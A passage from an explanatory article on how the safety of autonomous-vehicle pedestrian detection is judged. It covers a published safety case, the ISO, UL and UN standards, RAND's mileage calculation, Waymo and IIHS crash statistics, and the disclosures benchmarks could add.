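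The safety case's weak point is how few different people were in the test. The simulator offered eight characters, and the final test used three of them: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The results for women come from one character, as do the results for children. A good result for children would show only that the detector recognises that child from many angles, not that it recognises children in general. None of the eight characters uses a wheelchair, and the requirements exclude people who are sitting or lying on the road. But readers can see these limits in the safety case, whereas a nuScenes score is reported without the list of types it leaves out.

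Borg and colleagues tested the whole system too. They chose 25 of 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and direction, so that every pair of settings occurred together at least once. In 13 more scenarios, an object such as a cone or a cube crossed the road and the car was not supposed to brake. They repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%. Testing pairs is efficient but can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as when the pedestrian is a child, far away and running.

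These tests measure whether the car brakes and whether it hits the pedestrian. Those outcomes can differ from the detector's result on an image. In two examples, the detector's box overlapped the pedestrian too little, so it counted as a false positive, even though braking would have been correct.

The hazard analysis treats a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. A robotaxi has no driver, so its detector would need much stricter limits on misses. Even for this narrow system, the University of York method that Borg and colleagues followed required 34 separate pieces of evidence and documentation.

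### What standards and regulators require

SMIRK's developers followed ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers a camera that works as designed but cannot recognise a fire truck through the glare of the truck's lights, as well as the "functional insufficiency" that NHTSA's Jonathan Morrison described in July 2026.

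Under ISO 21448, a developer identifies what could trigger dangerous behaviour, tests the dangerous scenarios it already knows about, and then searches for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer has to change the system and repeat the process. A benchmark can help test the known scenarios it includes, but it helps little in finding unknown ones, because its class list and filters fix in advance what can count as a failure.

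ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar thinking to the AI components of vehicles. It covers how developers specify and check their training and test data, and how they monitor a component after release. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle and lists topics the case must address. Neither sets a minimum detection score, so the developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient.

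Some regulations do include numerical requirements or targets. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system limited to 60 km/h to detect vehicles at least 46 metres ahead. That is slightly more than the 44 metres a car needs to stop from that speed, assuming one second of reaction time and firm braking. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require scenario tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. The rules also include a suggested target of one death per 10 million hours of operation.

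The United States has no federal approval procedure for driverless cars, and manufacturers certify their own compliance with vehicle standards. A 2024 federal rule on automatic emergency braking includes track tests with pedestrian dummies, in daylight and in darkness. A car passes these tests if it avoids contact, regardless of its detector's benchmark score.

### Counting miles instead

A company could avoid the five assumptions by measuring the outcome directly, if it could drive far enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far that is. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

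n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. This figure comes from the 3/n rule in the ambulance example, with miles in place of ambulances. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

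One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles and two deaths to 578 million. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths. By the same rule, showing that a fleet meets the EU's suggested target would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This does not affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. They used the normal approximation for the 8.8 billion miles, but it should be accurate enough with 96 expected deaths.

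The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but a fleet gets new software as it accumulates miles, so its total mileage covers a mixture of versions. Kalra and Paddock concluded in 2016 that test driving alone cannot prove safety before release. This still holds, although one fleet has now driven almost the calculated distance in commercial service.

### What robotaxi crash records show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares Waymo's own analysis with the study by IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund.

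| | Waymo | IIHS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | to June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Crashes that a driver would normally report to police | – | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |
| Injury crashes involving pedestrians | 93% fewer | – |

The two analyses corrected for unreported human crashes in different ways. Waymo raised the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. IIHS removed Waymo crashes that a person would probably not have reported. Their figures for injuries are almost the same, so it is unlikely that either correction produced the result. Without its correction, Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%.

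The IIHS figure depends on judgement, since the researchers classed only 22% of 736 driverless and supervised crashes, from several companies, as serious enough to report. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. But the gap between Waymo and human drivers is large. Smart Cities Dive gives their rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, respectively. Waymo had 64 reportable driverless crashes, and human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance. For the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 Waymo crashes.

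Results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

Waymo's researchers wrote *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the peer-reviewed paper that sets out the method, so authorship is a fair concern. Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluations and point to the small number of severe crashes and the restriction to mapped city roads. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so others can repeat the analysis. The company also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer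 Swiss Re that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models.

Other companies' safety is much harder to assess. IIHS notes that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. Tesla had driven about 380,000 miles without supervision by late July 2026, according to Electrek. Human drivers would have about 1.5 reportable crashes over that distance, so even a record with no crashes would be weak evidence of safety.

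Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not list them separately. Its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, contains about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. If none of its crashes had been fatal, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate in the RAND calculation. That human rate also includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only passenger cars on city streets.

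These figures are much better evidence of safety than a detection score because they reflect how the whole vehicle performs, but they are too coarse to test perception. Waymo had seven injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had about 93. Seven crashes are too few to show whether its cars detect children or wheelchair users worse than other people. About half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, the type with the smallest reduction relative to human drivers, at 48%. Braking for false detections could have contributed to some of these, but so could inattentive drivers behind the car, and the totals don't separate the two causes.

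The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles, so it has no bearing on the construction-zone failures that led California to bar the cars from its freeways. Waymo uses a safety case before release to argue that a new software version is safe enough. It uses crash statistics afterwards to check whether that process worked, not as proof that the new version is safe enough.

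### What public benchmarks are good for, and what they should disclose

Fong and colleagues describe nuScenes as a benchmark for evaluating and comparing models. Comparing two detectors requires much weaker assumptions than claiming that one is safe. Both run on the same recordings and are scored against the same annotations, so many flaws in the test affect them about equally. The lack of ambulances changes the ranking only if one detector is better at finding ambulances than the other. A university group without a car can also afford to run the comparison, and keeping the test annotations private makes it harder to tune a detector to them.

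A developer can sensibly use such a ranking to decide which designs to try, and then retrain and test them for its own vehicle. To help with that decision, a benchmark report should disclose:

- how many annotated objects each rule removed, by type and distance
- recall and false alarms per hour at a stated confidence threshold, chosen without using the test scenes
- separate results by distance, visibility and time of day
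- the number of distinct objects behind each result, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated boxes on the same object
- the share of objects that the detector missed for a full second or longer
- how close the training locations are to the test locations, and what outside data the detector used
- an estimate of how many objects the annotators missed

Most of this requires no new annotations. If a benchmark keeps its test labels private, the organisers would have to calculate the results themselves, but their server already receives every detector's boxes. The estimate of missing objects would take more work, because people would have to recheck a sample of scenes.
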